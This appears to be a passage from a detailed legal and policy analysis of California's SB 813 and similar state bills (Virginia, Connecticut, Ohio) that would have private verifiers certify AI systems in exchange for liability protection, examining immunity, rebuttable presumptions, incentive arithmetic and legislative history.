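The Children's Advocacy Institute, Tech Equity, and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), a project of California Common Cause, also wrote jointly that a developer under commercial pressure could recklessly cut corners and keep its protection. In their example, an armed AI drone accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The developer is immune if the system was certified, even if the attorney general has started to remove the MRO's designation and the MRO has begun to decertify the developer. The bill's text supports this conclusion, because immunity depended only on whether the certificate was in force when the injury happened.

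The groups also objected to handing public power to private bodies, because neither elected legislators nor, in any detail, the attorney general would decide how much risk was acceptable. They noted that an MRO would be hard to remove, since misleading statements had to be "material", failures to follow the plan systematic, and harm "significant". They doubted that any organization in the country, except perhaps the sponsor, could meet the qualifications.

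The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the bill as an alternative to heavier regulation. But it also warned that if MROs gained enforcement powers, they could face challenges similar to those faced by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees stockbrokers. FINRA's predecessors began as voluntary associations, and the federal government gradually gave them powers to make and enforce rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against FINRA in a dispute over expelling a brokerage without adequate government oversight.

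The comparison with FINRA is imperfect because a brokerage that FINRA expels can be forced out of business, whereas a developer that an MRO rejected could go on selling its product. The ruling also concerned the separation of powers in the federal government, and California has its own limits on delegation. Under SB 813, an MRO's greater power was over people outside the arrangement. By issuing a certificate, this private body could remove an injured person's right to compensation, even though that person had no part in choosing the MRO and could not appeal its decision.

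### Fathom and the case for the bill

Fathom says in its *Open Letter* that it is funded by philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers. It sponsored SB 813 through its advocacy arm, Meridian, with Hadfield and Ball as advisers. Freedman had earlier run Colorado's introduction of legal cannabis. He says that system succeeded because officials were free to revise the rules when unexpected problems appeared, such as those with edible products, and he wants the same flexibility for AI.

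Fathom was independent of the developers, but it had its own interest in the bill it was promoting. The bill would create a new kind of organization, and Fathom expected to be one of the few that qualified. That doesn't show its arguments were wrong, but it gave legislators good reason to examine the qualifications closely.

In *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, Freedman explains why Fathom chose lawsuits as the incentive. Tort law exists in every state, so a standard of care that develops in one can influence the others. It also covers physical injury and property damage, which Fathom considered among the most significant near-term dangers. Freedman cites polling in which 65% of voters said they would trust a coalition of AI companies, scholars and policy experts to develop guardrails, against 45% for the federal government. The polling is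 weak evidence of support for SB 813, because the coalition included AI companies, while the bill directed the attorney general to look for independence from them.

More than 20 academics and other experts, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter supporting the bill. Like Hadfield and Clark, they argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies to regulate it well. This is a reasonable case for letting specialists write the standards, but it doesn't explain why their certificate should prevent lawsuits.

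Hadfield and Freedman addressed that question more directly in their interview with Cognitive Revolution. By then McNerney had agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption, so they were defending weaker protection. Hadfield argued that courts decide what a company should have done only after someone has been hurt and has brought a lawsuit, which many people can't afford to do, while a certifier can decide it beforehand. Freedman said that the aim should be fewer injuries, and that a company that could prove it was causing less harm deserved some reward.

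They also responded to the comparison with the credit-rating agencies that approved bad mortgage investments before 2008. Hadfield said that governments had required companies to use those agencies, had protected the agencies from liability for their ratings, and had not supervised how well they worked. With licensed regulators, a government would check their results. Freedman added that the government should also examine their finances, because a certifier that needs to approve four out of five AI companies to survive will find a way to approve them.

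These are sensible conditions, but the March text met few of them. It had each MRO audit its own funding and independence, and did not require an MRO to show that it could afford to turn customers away. If an MRO could use the certificate as a defense when sued by an injured person, the bill would also have repeated the immunity that Hadfield blamed for the rating agencies' failure.

Hadfield mentioned that the federal government had restricted lawsuits over vaccines and over the September 11 attacks. In both cases, it created a fund to compensate the injured. SB 813 restricted lawsuits without creating a fund. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) treats no-fault compensation and immunity in exchange for audits as separate policies, but a legislature could combine them. The family in the self-driving example would then have received some compensation.

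### Testing the incentive argument

The committee staff and the bill's supporters disagreed about whether a liability shield would make AI safer or more dangerous. The following calculation, which uses invented numbers, shows that either could be right.

Suppose a developer's product has a 5% chance of causing $100 million in harm, and a $2 million precaution would reduce that chance to 2%. The expected harm (probability times loss) would fall from $5 million to $2 million. This $3 million reduction is greater than the precaution's cost, so the developer should take the precaution.

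If the certifier does not ask for the precaution and the developer cares only about money, whether the developer takes the precaution depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for.

| Legal rule | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for all harm | $5.0 million | $4.0 million | Takes the precaution |
| Immunity | $0 | $2.0 million | Skips it |
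| No certificate; plaintiffs win 80% of the time | $4.0 million | $3.6 million | Takes the precaution |
| Certificate lowers their chance to 60% | $3.0 million | $3.2 million | Skips it |

Under immunity, the developer saves $2 million by skipping the precaution, and other people bear an expected $5 million in harm. The developer also skips it in the last row, where plaintiffs still win most of their cases, so a complete shield isn't necessary to change its decision. If plaintiffs have less than a two-thirds chance of winning, the precaution saves the developer less in expected damages than its $2 million cost.

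The first row is probably the least realistic. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects that courts will not impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). In an ordinary negligence case, taking the precaution would also make the developer look more careful to a jury. Suppose plaintiffs win 80% of the time against a developer that skipped the precaution but only 30% against one that took it. The developer's expected costs are then $4 million without the precaution and $2.6 million with it, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. If a certificate halves both chances, the costs become $2 million and $2.3 million, and the developer skips the precaution again.

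If the certifier does require the precaution, a developer that wants immunity has to spend the $2 million plus the certifier's fee. Without a certificate, its cheapest option under strict liability is to take the precaution and expect to pay $2 million in damages, for a total of $4 million. It will therefore seek certification if the fee is less than $2 million. The product is as safe as it would be under strict liability, but the injured people bear the remaining $2 million of expected harm.

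Immunity for certified developers can even make the product safer than lawsuits alone would. If plaintiffs have a 50% chance of winning against an uncertified developer, whether or not it took the precaution, the developer expects to pay $2.5 million without the precaution and a total of $3 million with it, so it skips the precaution. Certification with immunity costs $2 million plus the fee. If the fee is under $500,000, the developer gets certified and takes the precaution. This situation best fits the supporters' argument, and with these numbers it arises when the plaintiffs' chance of winning is between 40% and about 67%. Above that range, lawsuits alone would be enough to make the developer take the precaution. Below it, the developer expects to pay less than $2 million in lawsuits, so it chooses neither the precaution nor certification.

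The supporters' case therefore depends heavily on what the certifier requires, which the March text left to the MROs. A rival MRO that did not require the precaution would save each client $2 million, so it could charge a higher fee and still cost clients less overall. The attorney general might not notice for years. If the lenient MRO certified 20 such products, there would be about a 36% chance that none caused harm, assuming the risks were independent. Freedman's proposal to judge certifiers by their results would work better for minor car accidents, which happen often enough to measure.

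Even a strict certifier can require only the precautions it knows about. Suppose the developer later discovers a $1 million repair that would reduce the remaining risk from 2% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the repair cuts the developer's expected liability by $1.5 million, so the developer makes it. With immunity, the developer saves nothing by making the repair unless the MRO finds out and threatens to withdraw the certificate. The staff had this kind of case in mind when they wrote that certified developers would have little economic reason to keep assessing new risks.

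### When lawsuits deter poorly

The threat of lawsuits may not be enough, partly because causation can be hard to prove. Ball notes in *How should AI liability work*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that plaintiffs have often struggled to show that software led to physical harm. Courts may also have trouble deciding whether a developer could have foreseen the behavior of a system that acts autonomously, according to a California Assembly analysis of AB 316, another 2025 bill.

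Legislators can make lawsuits over AI harm easier to win. AB 316, for example, proposed to stop defendants from arguing that the AI had acted autonomously. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which opposed SB 813, was one of AB 316's sponsors. These lawsuits may also be less difficult to win than they seem. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need to understand a system's inner workings to assign liability.

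The other reason is that a company can't pay more than it has. Economists call a defendant that can't cover the damages it owes judgment-proof. Imagine a developer worth $20 billion whose model has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. A $500 million precaution would halve the risk and save society an expected $1 billion. But the developer can lose only its $20 billion, so halving the risk saves it an expected $100 million. It skips the precaution even under strict liability, unless an insurer or an investor insists.

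Both points support some form of regulation before harm occurs. They give much weaker support to a voluntary certificate, because whatever weakens the threat of a lawsuit also reduces the value of protection from it. In the $200 billion example, full immunity is worth $200 million to the developer, which is 1% of the most it can lose. The developer would not spend $500 million on the precaution to get that immunity. Difficulty proving causation has the same effect, because it lowers the plaintiffs' chance of winning below the level at which a developer would want a certificate.

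Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, made a related criticism in The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*. He argued that private governance of this kind depends on liability remaining frightening and unpredictable, so improving liability law would undermine it. He also doubted that money would deter developers who believe that a sufficiently powerful model will transform the world and make them enormously rich. A lawsuit that bankrupted such a company would come after the damage, and an MRO could withhold or withdraw its certificate but had no authority to stop a dangerous release.

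Freedman accepted part of this. He told Cognitive Revolution that he would like to amend SB 813 so that the immunity did not cover the largest harms. Victims could then still sue for whatever the company could pay, but the certificate would give developers no additional reason to prevent a catastrophe. A legal requirement to take precautions would not depend on how much the developer had to lose. CITED and its allies had recommended such a requirement in their letter to the committee, writing that legislators should regulate AI developers like makers of other products that can cause substantial harm.

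## April 2025 to January 2026: from immunity to a presumption of due care

The Senate Judiciary Committee kept certification voluntary but did not accept the immunity. On April 29, 2025, it approved SB 813 10–0 after McNerney agreed to replace the complete defense with a rebuttable presumption. Three senators did not vote, including Weber Pierson, who had questioned the choice of the attorney general.

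Under the new wording, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff printed in their analysis, a court would presume "due care on the part of the developer" if an MRO had certified the model or application at the time of the injury. The plaintiff could overcome the presumption by introducing "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". The May 1 version used the term "reasonable care", which means the same thing in negligence law. The new wording had no exception for intentional misconduct and didn't need one, since a presumption of due care wouldn't defeat a claim that the developer meant to cause harm.

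McNerney also accepted closer supervision of the MROs. The attorney general would have to adopt regulations that set minimum requirements for MROs' plans and address conflicts of interest. The conflict-of-interest rules would require MROs to report on their directors, donors and income from certification, but each MRO would still audit its own independence.

### Which kind of presumption it was

Section 601 of California's Evidence Code divides rebuttable presumptions into two kinds. The weaker kind affects only the burden of producing evidence, and under section 604 it lasts until someone introduces evidence that would support the opposite finding. The stronger kind affects the burden of proof, and under section 606 the party it operates against must disprove the presumed fact.

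Many California statutes specify which kind of presumption they create. SB 813 did not, so a court would have had to work it out.

The wording fits section 604 much better. It lets the plaintiff overcome the presumption by introducing evidence, and it does not require her to persuade anyone that the developer was careless. It also leaves the decision to "the court", which normally means the judge. Judges decide whether a party has produced enough evidence for a question to reach the jury, while the jury decides whether a party has met its burden of proof.

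The Evidence Code's own test supports the opposite reading. When a statute doesn't label a presumption, courts classify the presumption by its purpose. It affects only the burden of producing evidence if its sole purpose is to make the particular lawsuit easier to decide (section 603). It affects the burden of proof if it serves some wider public policy, such as protecting the validity of marriages (section 605). SB 813 plainly had a wider purpose, which was to persuade developers to seek certification.

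A court would probably have followed the wording, because a specific rule for overcoming one presumption normally prevails over a general rule for classifying presumptions. The legislative history also supports this reading, since the amendment was a response to the staff's objection that the bill took away injured people's claims. But a developer would have had a credible argument for the stronger kind of presumption, and the drafters could have resolved the ambiguity by adding a phrase.

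### What an expert witness would change

Suppose the lawyers for the patient in the hospital case have not found the engineer's message. They hire a security specialist, who reproduces the attack and writes a report concluding that ordinary testing before release would have exposed the flaw. Under the amendment only admissible evidence counted, and the report itself is probably hearsay, so the specialist would have to testify or sign a sworn declaration. The judge could also exclude the specialist's opinion if it rested on speculation.

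If the presumption affects the burden of producing evidence, it ends as soon as the judge finds that the specialist's opinion is admissible and contradicts it. The jury hears both sides' evidence, including the certificate, but the judge does not instruct it to presume due care. The developer can still argue that passing an MRO's audit shows it was careful.

If the presumption affects the burden of proof, it still applies despite the specialist's opinion. The jury weighs that opinion against the certificate and the developer's own experts. If it finds the two sides equally convincing, the patient loses, as she would without the presumption, because section 521 of the Evidence Code already requires a person who alleges carelessness to prove it. The California Law Revision Commission, which drafted the code, noted in its comment on section 606 that a presumption has no effect if the party it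 operates against already has the same burden of proof, and that judges should not instruct the jury about such a presumption. The developer might therefore not have received even the jury instruction that makes the stronger kind of presumption attractive.

So in an ordinary negligence trial, it hardly matters whether the certificate's presumption affects the burden of producing evidence or the burden of proof. It could matter if the developer had also broken a safety statute, because section 669 would then generally require the developer to justify the violation. If the certificate's presumption affected only the burden of producing evidence, proof of the violation would be contrary evidence and would end the presumption. If it affected the burden of proof, the judge would face two conflicting presumptions, and SB 813 had no rule for choosing between them.

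The presumption's main value would have come before trial. A California defendant that asks a judge to end a suit early must first make some showing of its own, not just assert that the plaintiff has no evidence. A certificate could easily have met that requirement, and the patient would then have needed the specialist's declaration to continue her case. Such experts are expensive and may need access to the developer's records. A patient with permanent brain damage has a claim large enough to justify the cost, but someone with a $20,000 property loss may not. The presumption would probably have protected developers best against small claims, though they fear large ones more.

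### Strict liability and businesses that use certified AI

Unlike the March defense, the presumption gave developers no real protection against strict product liability. It applied to the same personal injury and property damage lawsuits but established only that the developer had been careful. If a court treated the model as a product, the patient could concede that the developer took every reasonable precaution and still win under *Barker*.

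The developer could offer the certificate and the MRO's test results as evidence that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, but the ordinary rules would apply, unchanged by SB 813. The staff's analysis focused on negligence, so the loss of protection against strict liability may have been unintended. It would probably have made the dispute over whether AI is a product or a service more important, because plaintiffs injured by certified models would have had a strong reason to plead strict liability, and developers an equally strong reason to insist that they sold a service.

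The amendment also protected fewer defendants. Anyone sued over a certified product could apparently have used the March defense, including the fleet company in the staff's example about self-driving vehicles. The presumption covered only developers, which the bill defined as people who develop an AI model or application deployed in the state. The pedestrian's family could therefore sue the fleet company under ordinary negligence law, and the company's decision to ignore safety problems would be strong evidence against it. The family would need more evidence against the developer, perhaps proof that the fleet company had told the developer about its concerns.

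It is less clear how the presumption would have applied to companies that build on other companies' models. A great many AI products are built this way. A start-up that turned a certified model into an uncertified medical chatbot would have been a developer, because it developed an application. The presumption applied if the model or application "in question" had a certificate, and the start-up could have argued that the model was in question too. The better reading is that a developer needed a certificate for its own product, since otherwise it would get credit for another company's care, but the text did not quite require this.

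### Delay in the Senate Appropriations Committee

SB 813 went next to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills would cost the state. In an analysis for a hearing on May 12, 2025, the committee's staff described the Department of Justice's cost of designating MROs as unknown but potentially significant. The bill now allowed the attorney general to recover reasonable costs through fees, but Fathom expected only a handful of organizations to qualify, so each might have had to pay a large share of them.

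The staff also expected more work for the trial courts. A full court day costs about $10,500 in staff time, and they warned that more than ten added days could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They thought the presumption might encourage people to bring claims they would not otherwise bring, which is hard to follow because it helped only defendants. Their other reason, that cases could become more complex, is more convincing, because lawyers would have argued about what kind of presumption it was and what evidence would rebut it. Even so, Californians filed more than 4.8 million cases in 2023–24, and lawsuits over certified AI would have added very few.

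The fiscal analysis did not cover whether the attorney general's office had the technical expertise to judge an MRO's plan. The Judiciary Committee's staff had reported that several groups doubted the office's expertise and resources. Fees could pay for more employees but would not guarantee that the state could recruit people who understood frontier models.

The committee placed the bill on its suspense file, where it collects bills with significant costs and decides on them together. On May 23 it held SB 813 there, according to Plural Policy's *SB 813* (2025). That ended the bill's progress for the year, but California's legislative sessions last two years, so the bill could still advance if it passed the Senate by the end of January 2026.

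Fathom used the delay to revise its plan. In October 2025 Freedman said that a refined bill would appear in 2026 and would change the type of legal protection companies received, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight*. He expected two similar bills in other states soon, with more to follow, and hoped the idea would become a national model even without federal legislation. He still described the arrangement as an exchange in which a company that met a heightened standard in a particular area, such as children's safety, would gain protection from some legal risk.

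### The January 2026 version

On January 5, 2026, McNerney replaced most of the bill's text. The new version, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, called the private bodies independent verification organizations and moved their supervision from the attorney general to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission within the Government Operations Agency.

The commission would have eight members. The governor would appoint six: two people with knowledge of small AI companies and of frontier AI, representatives of civil society, workers and research institutions, and an expert in ethics. The attorney general and the director of emergency services, or their deputies, would take the other two seats. Members could not work for an AI developer or deployer, or own shares in an AI company except through a fund. They could not take a job with an IVO for a year after leaving the commission.

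The change partly addressed the complaint about expertise, because members would need qualifications in AI technology or policy. But they would receive only $100 for each day of work, plus expenses, so the state would be asking people who understood frontier AI to give up industry jobs for what looks like a part-time post. The Chamber of Commerce still objected to a later, seven-member version of the commission, arguing that no seven people could know enough to judge AI standards in fields as different as health care, finance and transportation, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's July 2026 analysis.

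The January text required more of the verifiers. An applicant would have to propose a definition of acceptable risk, with measurable targets and a method for checking that certified products continued to meet them. This was an improvement on the March 2025 text, which had left "acceptable" undefined, although a private applicant would still write the definition. The applicant would also need a way to learn about later changes to a model, including fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. The bill had become weaker on conflicts of interest. The May text required the attorney general to adopt rules on them, whereas the January text only permitted the commission to do so.

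IVOs would now also check deployers, the businesses that put AI systems into use. But the bill no longer included the presumption, so neither deployers nor developers would get any special protection in court.

### Why summaries still mentioned the presumption

Many summaries of the January version are wrong about this. LegiPlex, a legislative tracker, described the new commission alongside MROs and a presumption of reasonable care. AI Law Wiki's *News-California-SB-813-AI-Safety-Commission-2026* (2026) listed IVOs that the commission would designate and MROs that the attorney general would designate, as if the state would have both.

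The confusion probably arises because California publishes amended bills with deleted and new language in the same document. When a website removes the formatting, the deleted words look like part of the current bill. On CalMatters' page, the sentence about the presumption appears in the January digest, the official summary at the start of the bill. But that sentence refers to certification by an MRO, and the January version had no MROs. The clean digest in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* (2026) omits the sentence. The sections of the January text that would have become law covered the commission, the designation of IVOs, their plans and duties, and the commission's power to make regulations, but did not deal with lawsuits.

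Even the document senators had was confusing. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), prepared four days before the vote, listed the January provisions, with no presumption among them. But its cost section repeated the estimates from May 2025, including the Department of Justice's cost of designating MROs and the presumption's effect on the courts, and gave no estimate for the commission the bill would create. The analysis also attributed to IVOs a power to adopt regulations that the bill gave to the commission.

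The official history doesn't explain why McNerney removed the presumption. Cost may have been one reason, since dropping it also ended the staff's concern about the courts. Opposition from consumer groups may have been another. Fathom had less to lose than it might seem, because an expert's declaration could end the presumption, which made it worth little to a developer facing a large claim.

Without the presumption, a developer's reasons to seek certification were its reputation, possible favor from state purchasers, and whatever weight a court would give the certificate under existing law. The commission could recommend requirements for the state's own AI purchases but couldn't impose them. TechNet, still opposed, complained in the floor analysis that the bill "lacks clear incentives". TechNet was probably right, since Ball had predicted that some companies might decline to join even a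 scheme that offered a presumption. In the same document, Fathom still credited the bill with "legal risk mitigation", although the bill no longer contained any rule about legal risk.

### The Senate vote

The Senate Appropriations Committee approved the new version 5 to 2 on January 22, and the full Senate passed it 31 to 7 on January 27, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *CA Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, called the bill the Voluntary AI Standards Act. It compared certification to electrical standards and to the LEED ratings for green buildings, and did not mention legal protection.

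McNerney now defended the bill on different grounds, arguing that if Congress prevented states from regulating AI, voluntary standards would be the only tool left for making it safe. That is a reason to create standards, but it doesn't explain why a developer would pay to meet them. His office also overstated the supervision of IVOs, saying the commission could withdraw an IVO's approval at any time. The bill allowed this only on five grounds, such as a materially misleading plan or a material harm of the type the IVO was supposed to prevent.

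The Assembly did not assign SB 813 to a committee until May 4. By then Virginia had enacted the first state law on IVOs, which ordered a study of the idea, according to Fathom (2026).

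## Early 2026: Virginia, Connecticut, Ohio and Minnesota

Virginia's bill to license IVOs was reduced to a study. Measures in Connecticut, Ohio and Minnesota share so much of that bill's wording that they probably came from one template. All four made verification voluntary for developers. They differed in how much protection a developer would gain in court by using a verifier, from none in Virginia to near immunity in Ohio.

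### Virginia replaces licensing with a study

Delegate Cliff Hayes introduced the licensing bill in January 2026. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). An unpaid council of up to 12 members would help VITA assess and audit them.

On February 2, a House committee proposed a substitute that kept this structure, according to the Virginia General Assembly's text. An applicant would choose which risks it wanted to verify. For each risk, it would have to propose a definition of acceptable risk, measurable metrics, target levels for those metrics, and a way to check that verified products kept meeting the targets. VITA could grant a license only if the applicant was independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan was adequate. If the plan was adequate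 for only some risks, the license would cover only those risks.

One applicant might define acceptable risk for a medical chatbot as one dangerous answer in 10,000 test questions, and another as one in 1,000. VITA could reject either figure as inadequate, but the bill did not require it to hold both applicants to the same limit. In Hadfield and Clark's design, the government would set that limit.

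The substitute added some supervision. An IVO would have to notify VITA of any material change to its plan. VITA would have 180 days to disapprove the change, which could take effect in the meantime. The attorney general, or a deputy, would join the council.

The February version also added a sentence saying that nothing in the new law required a developer or deployer to seek verification. The January version had no such sentence, but it didn't impose that duty either. Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed SB 813, urged legislators to reject HB 797 as a "broad, mandatory third-party" verification regime. Its comment doesn't identify the version it addressed, but the description is wrong for both, because only bodies that wanted to act as IVOs had to get a license. If the group was responding to the January text, it may have inferred a duty from the lack of an explicit exemption,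 but the February text directly contradicted its description. The group's other objection, that nobody had clear evidence that such a scheme would make the public safer, is much stronger, given the record of the children's privacy programs.

Neither version protected a verified developer from lawsuits. Virginia courts would have given a certificate the same weight they already gave other evidence of compliance with a standard. Like California's January text, the bill gave developers little reason to hire the verifiers it created.

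HB 797 and a Senate bill, SB 384, both became orders to study the idea. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed them in April, according to Fathom (2026). Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires that commission, a legislative advisory body, to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission must consider the size of the risks, whether they can be measured, what other states do, and the cost. It has to examine licensing only if it first recommends a framework. The act does not list liability as a topic, so it would come up only if the commission looked at states that offer protection from lawsuits.

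In WVTF's public radio report *Delegate*, Hayes said that President Trump's executive order threatening states' broadband funds had stopped Virginia from regulating AI in 2026. This may explain why the licensing proposal became a study, although he was speaking about AI regulation in general. He has promised legislation in 2027 and expects it to cover chatbots, children's online safety and privacy, but he did not mention IVOs.

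The commission's report was due on November 1, 2026. It was still on the Virginia General Assembly's list of pending reports in August, and it is unclear whether the commission met the deadline. A separate legislative research body has warned that the office that drafts Virginia's bills has "limited technology law expertise", according to WVTF. That lack of expertise could slow any attempt to revive a licensing law, which would need careful drafting.

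### Connecticut writes its pilot twice

Connecticut went further and authorized a voluntary pilot program for IVOs. Its legislature had failed to pass a broad AI bill in 2025 after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto over possible harm to innovation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. In 2026 legislators passed a package of narrower rules on companion chatbots, hiring software, social media and whistleblowers, and Lamont signed it. The pilot was one of the smaller parts of that package.

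The pilot appeared in section 33 of Public Act 26-15, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). It was to run from July 1, 2027 to June 30, 2030. The Department of Consumer Protection could approve at most five IVOs and had to sign a memorandum of understanding with each. The memorandum would define the harms the IVO checked for, set minimum standards for its audits, and establish how it would suspend or revoke a verification. It would also require the IVO to reassess a model after a material change, such as one to its training data or intended use.

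Section 33 will never take effect because HB 5222, a consumer protection bill the General Assembly passed on May 6, 2026, repealed it and replaced it with a new pilot. The bill became the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), and LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026) lists its text as chaptered, which usually means enacted. Section 47 of the act therefore governs, and its pilot runs from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031.

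The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) calls the two versions "substantially similar", but the new one dropped the memoranda of understanding. Each IVO will now set its own minimum standards and procedures for suspending a verification. The department can still reject an application, but the bill no longer requires an agreement in which the department could negotiate the terms.

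The commissioner of consumer protection has broad power to remove an IVO, including when its participation "would not be in the public interest". The Virginia bill would have required VITA to revoke a license if a verified product caused a material harm of the type the IVO was meant to prevent. Connecticut's commissioner may remove an IVO for such a harm only if the harm reveals a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. Connecticut's approach is more sensible because even a good verifier will sometimes approve a product that later hurts someone.

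Money may be a bigger problem. The department must run the pilot "within available appropriations", and section 47 does not let it charge fees, so it will have to use whatever staff it can spare to judge technical plans from would-be verifiers of AI models.

The department must also evaluate the pilot by December 31, 2028, with help from a policy institute at the University of Connecticut. The legislature kept that deadline when it moved the starting date back three months, so there are at most 15 months between the two, and some of that time will go to reviewing applications. The evaluators should be able to count the companies that joined and compare the IVOs' results with their targets. They will probably have no verdicts to study, because a lawsuit over an injury in 2028 would hardly have begun.

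Fathom pointed to the votes on SB 5, which passed 32–4 in the Senate and 131–17 in the House, as a sign of growing support for independent verification. The votes are weak evidence of that, since legislators were voting on the whole package. HB 5222 also dealt with baby food, event tickets, mold removal and juice bars. The pilot did have supporters in both parties. Senator James Maroney, who championed it, said it balanced safeguards with innovation, and Representative David Rutigliano praised its "light regulatory touch". A voluntary pilot also gave Lamont much less to object to than the 2025 bill had.

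### What "evidentiary support" means

Fathom told companies that verification in Connecticut would bring "evidentiary support in the event of litigation". Both acts contain the same clause, which makes evidence that an IVO has verified a model admissible in a private lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, if the suit concerns a harm or risk within the verification's approved scope. A company cannot use this evidence against the attorney general or a state agency in an enforcement case.

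Fathom's phrase is accurate in a narrow sense. A verified developer can show the jury its certificate, but this doesn't change the plaintiff's burden of proof. A Connecticut court would probably have admitted a relevant certificate in most negligence cases anyway.

The clause may also exclude evidence that ordinary evidence law would have allowed, because it makes evidence of verification admissible "solely" in injury and property damage cases. IVOs in the pilot can also check for data privacy harms, but if customers sue a verified company only over a loss of privacy, the company apparently cannot mention its verification.

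One sentence in the clause is ambiguous. It excludes certificates from state enforcement cases, then says that they shall not create a "presumption, inference or defense in any such action". "Any such action" most naturally refers to the enforcement cases. If it also covered private lawsuits, jurors would hear about the certificate but could not infer from it that the developer had been careful, so there would be little point in admitting it.

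The evidence clause does not apply to a developer that acted willfully, wantonly or recklessly, materially misled the IVO, or failed to make a correction the IVO required. Read literally, these exceptions remove the whole clause, including the word "solely". The ordinary rules of evidence would then apply, and the certificate might well be admissible. Legislators presumably meant to stop such a developer from using its certificate, and a court would probably try to avoid the literal reading.

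In the hospital case, the patient's lawyers would ask the judge to exclude the certificate, using the engineer's message to argue that the release was reckless. The judge would have to form a view on recklessness before the jury had decided anything about the developer's conduct. If the judge admitted the certificate, the jury would weigh it against the message, much as it would without the statute.

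The pilot's closing date could also matter, because section 47 doesn't specify whether the evidence clause would still apply at a trial held after that date. Someone injured in 2030, for example, might not get to trial until 2032.

Under both acts, applicants propose the definition of acceptable risk and the targets, as they would have in Virginia, and the department decides whether to approve them. Fathom, however, also described the state as setting the safety goals.

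### Ohio's presumption against liability

Ohio's HB 628, which Representative Ty Mathews introduced on December 11, 2025, offers much stronger protection. The attorney general would license the IVOs with help from an advisory council. *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), a summary from the legislature's research staff, confirms that developers would not have to seek verification.

Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, a court hearing a claim for personal injury or property damage would apply "a rebuttable presumption against liability" if a licensed IVO had verified the product at the time of the injury. The presumption would apply only if the injury arose from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and did verify. If the license covered only one part of the market, such as medical software, the product would also have to belong to that part.

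To overcome the presumption, the plaintiff must first show that the defendant did at least one of the following:

- It engaged in intentional, willful or reckless misconduct.
- It obtained verification through material misrepresentations or omissions.
- It did not adhere to what it had told the IVO.
- It failed to meet an express condition of the verification.
- It did not tell the IVO about new risks, known weaknesses in its safeguards, or other information that the IVO required.
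- It did not carry out a correction that the IVO had prescribed.

The plaintiff must then show that this conduct was a proximate cause of the injury, one close enough to carry legal responsibility. She must prove both points by clear and convincing evidence, which Ohio courts describe as enough to produce a firm belief. If jurors thought it 65% likely that a developer had hidden a weakness from its IVO, the plaintiff would win that point in an ordinary trial but probably lose it under HB 628. Ohio generally requires this level of proof for punitive damages, but the bill would require it even when a plaintiff sought only her medical costs.

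The list does not include ordinary carelessness. A plaintiff who proved that the developer had been careless could still lose if the developer had been honest with the IVO and followed its instructions. The bill calls this protection a presumption, but for negligence claims it works as an immunity with exceptions.

The bill presumes that the defendant is not liable at all, so it would also defeat most strict liability claims, unlike California's 2025 presumption of due care. Like California's first bill, it covers injuries caused by the developer's own mistakes as well as by other people's misuse.

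Other defendants could apparently use the presumption, since it depends on the product's status and not on who obtained the certificate. The fleet company in the California staff's self-driving example would probably qualify. Its decision to keep dangerous vehicles on the road might count as reckless, which would give the pedestrian's family a better chance than they would have had under the original SB 813. But most of the exceptions concern misleading or otherwise dealing with the IVO, so they would be unlikely to apply to a company that never dealt with one.

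### The hospital patient in Ohio

The engineer's message would help the hospital patient more in Ohio than it would have under California's first bill. It describes a known weakness in the safeguards, so if the developer withheld it from an IVO that required such information, one of the exceptions applies. She would still have to prove that withholding it caused her injury. She would need evidence, meeting the higher standard, that the IVO would have demanded a repair or withdrawn its verification if it had known, and that either step would have stopped the attack.

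Suppose instead that the developer passed the warning on to the IVO, which wrongly decided that the flaw was minor. Because the developer was honest and followed instructions, the patient can win only by proving that the release was reckless, and the developer will answer that an independent expert had approved it. She would lose because of a mistake by a verifier she did not choose. The Consumer Attorneys of California had made the same complaint about SB 813.

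The bill does give developers a reason to choose their IVO carefully. The attorney general must revoke an IVO's license if a verified product causes a material harm of the type the IVO was meant to prevent, unless it is in the public interest to give the IVO a chance to fix the problem. The presumption requires verification by a licensed IVO at the time of the injury. A revocation would therefore probably end the protection for every other company the IVO had verified, as in Ball's design, although the bill does not specify what happens to existing verifications.

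Supervision is weaker when an IVO changes its standards. It can adopt a new plan as soon as it notifies the attorney general, who then has six months to object. An IVO could relax its requirements in January and verify products under the looser rules until the attorney general objected in June. Companies would presumably have the legal protection for injuries that occurred in the meantime.

Murphy (2026) predicts in *H.B. 628 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* that the presumption could lead people to file fewer lawsuits or help courts dismiss them sooner, although it would affect very few cases at first. That is more plausible than the opposite worry of California's fiscal staff about SB 813.

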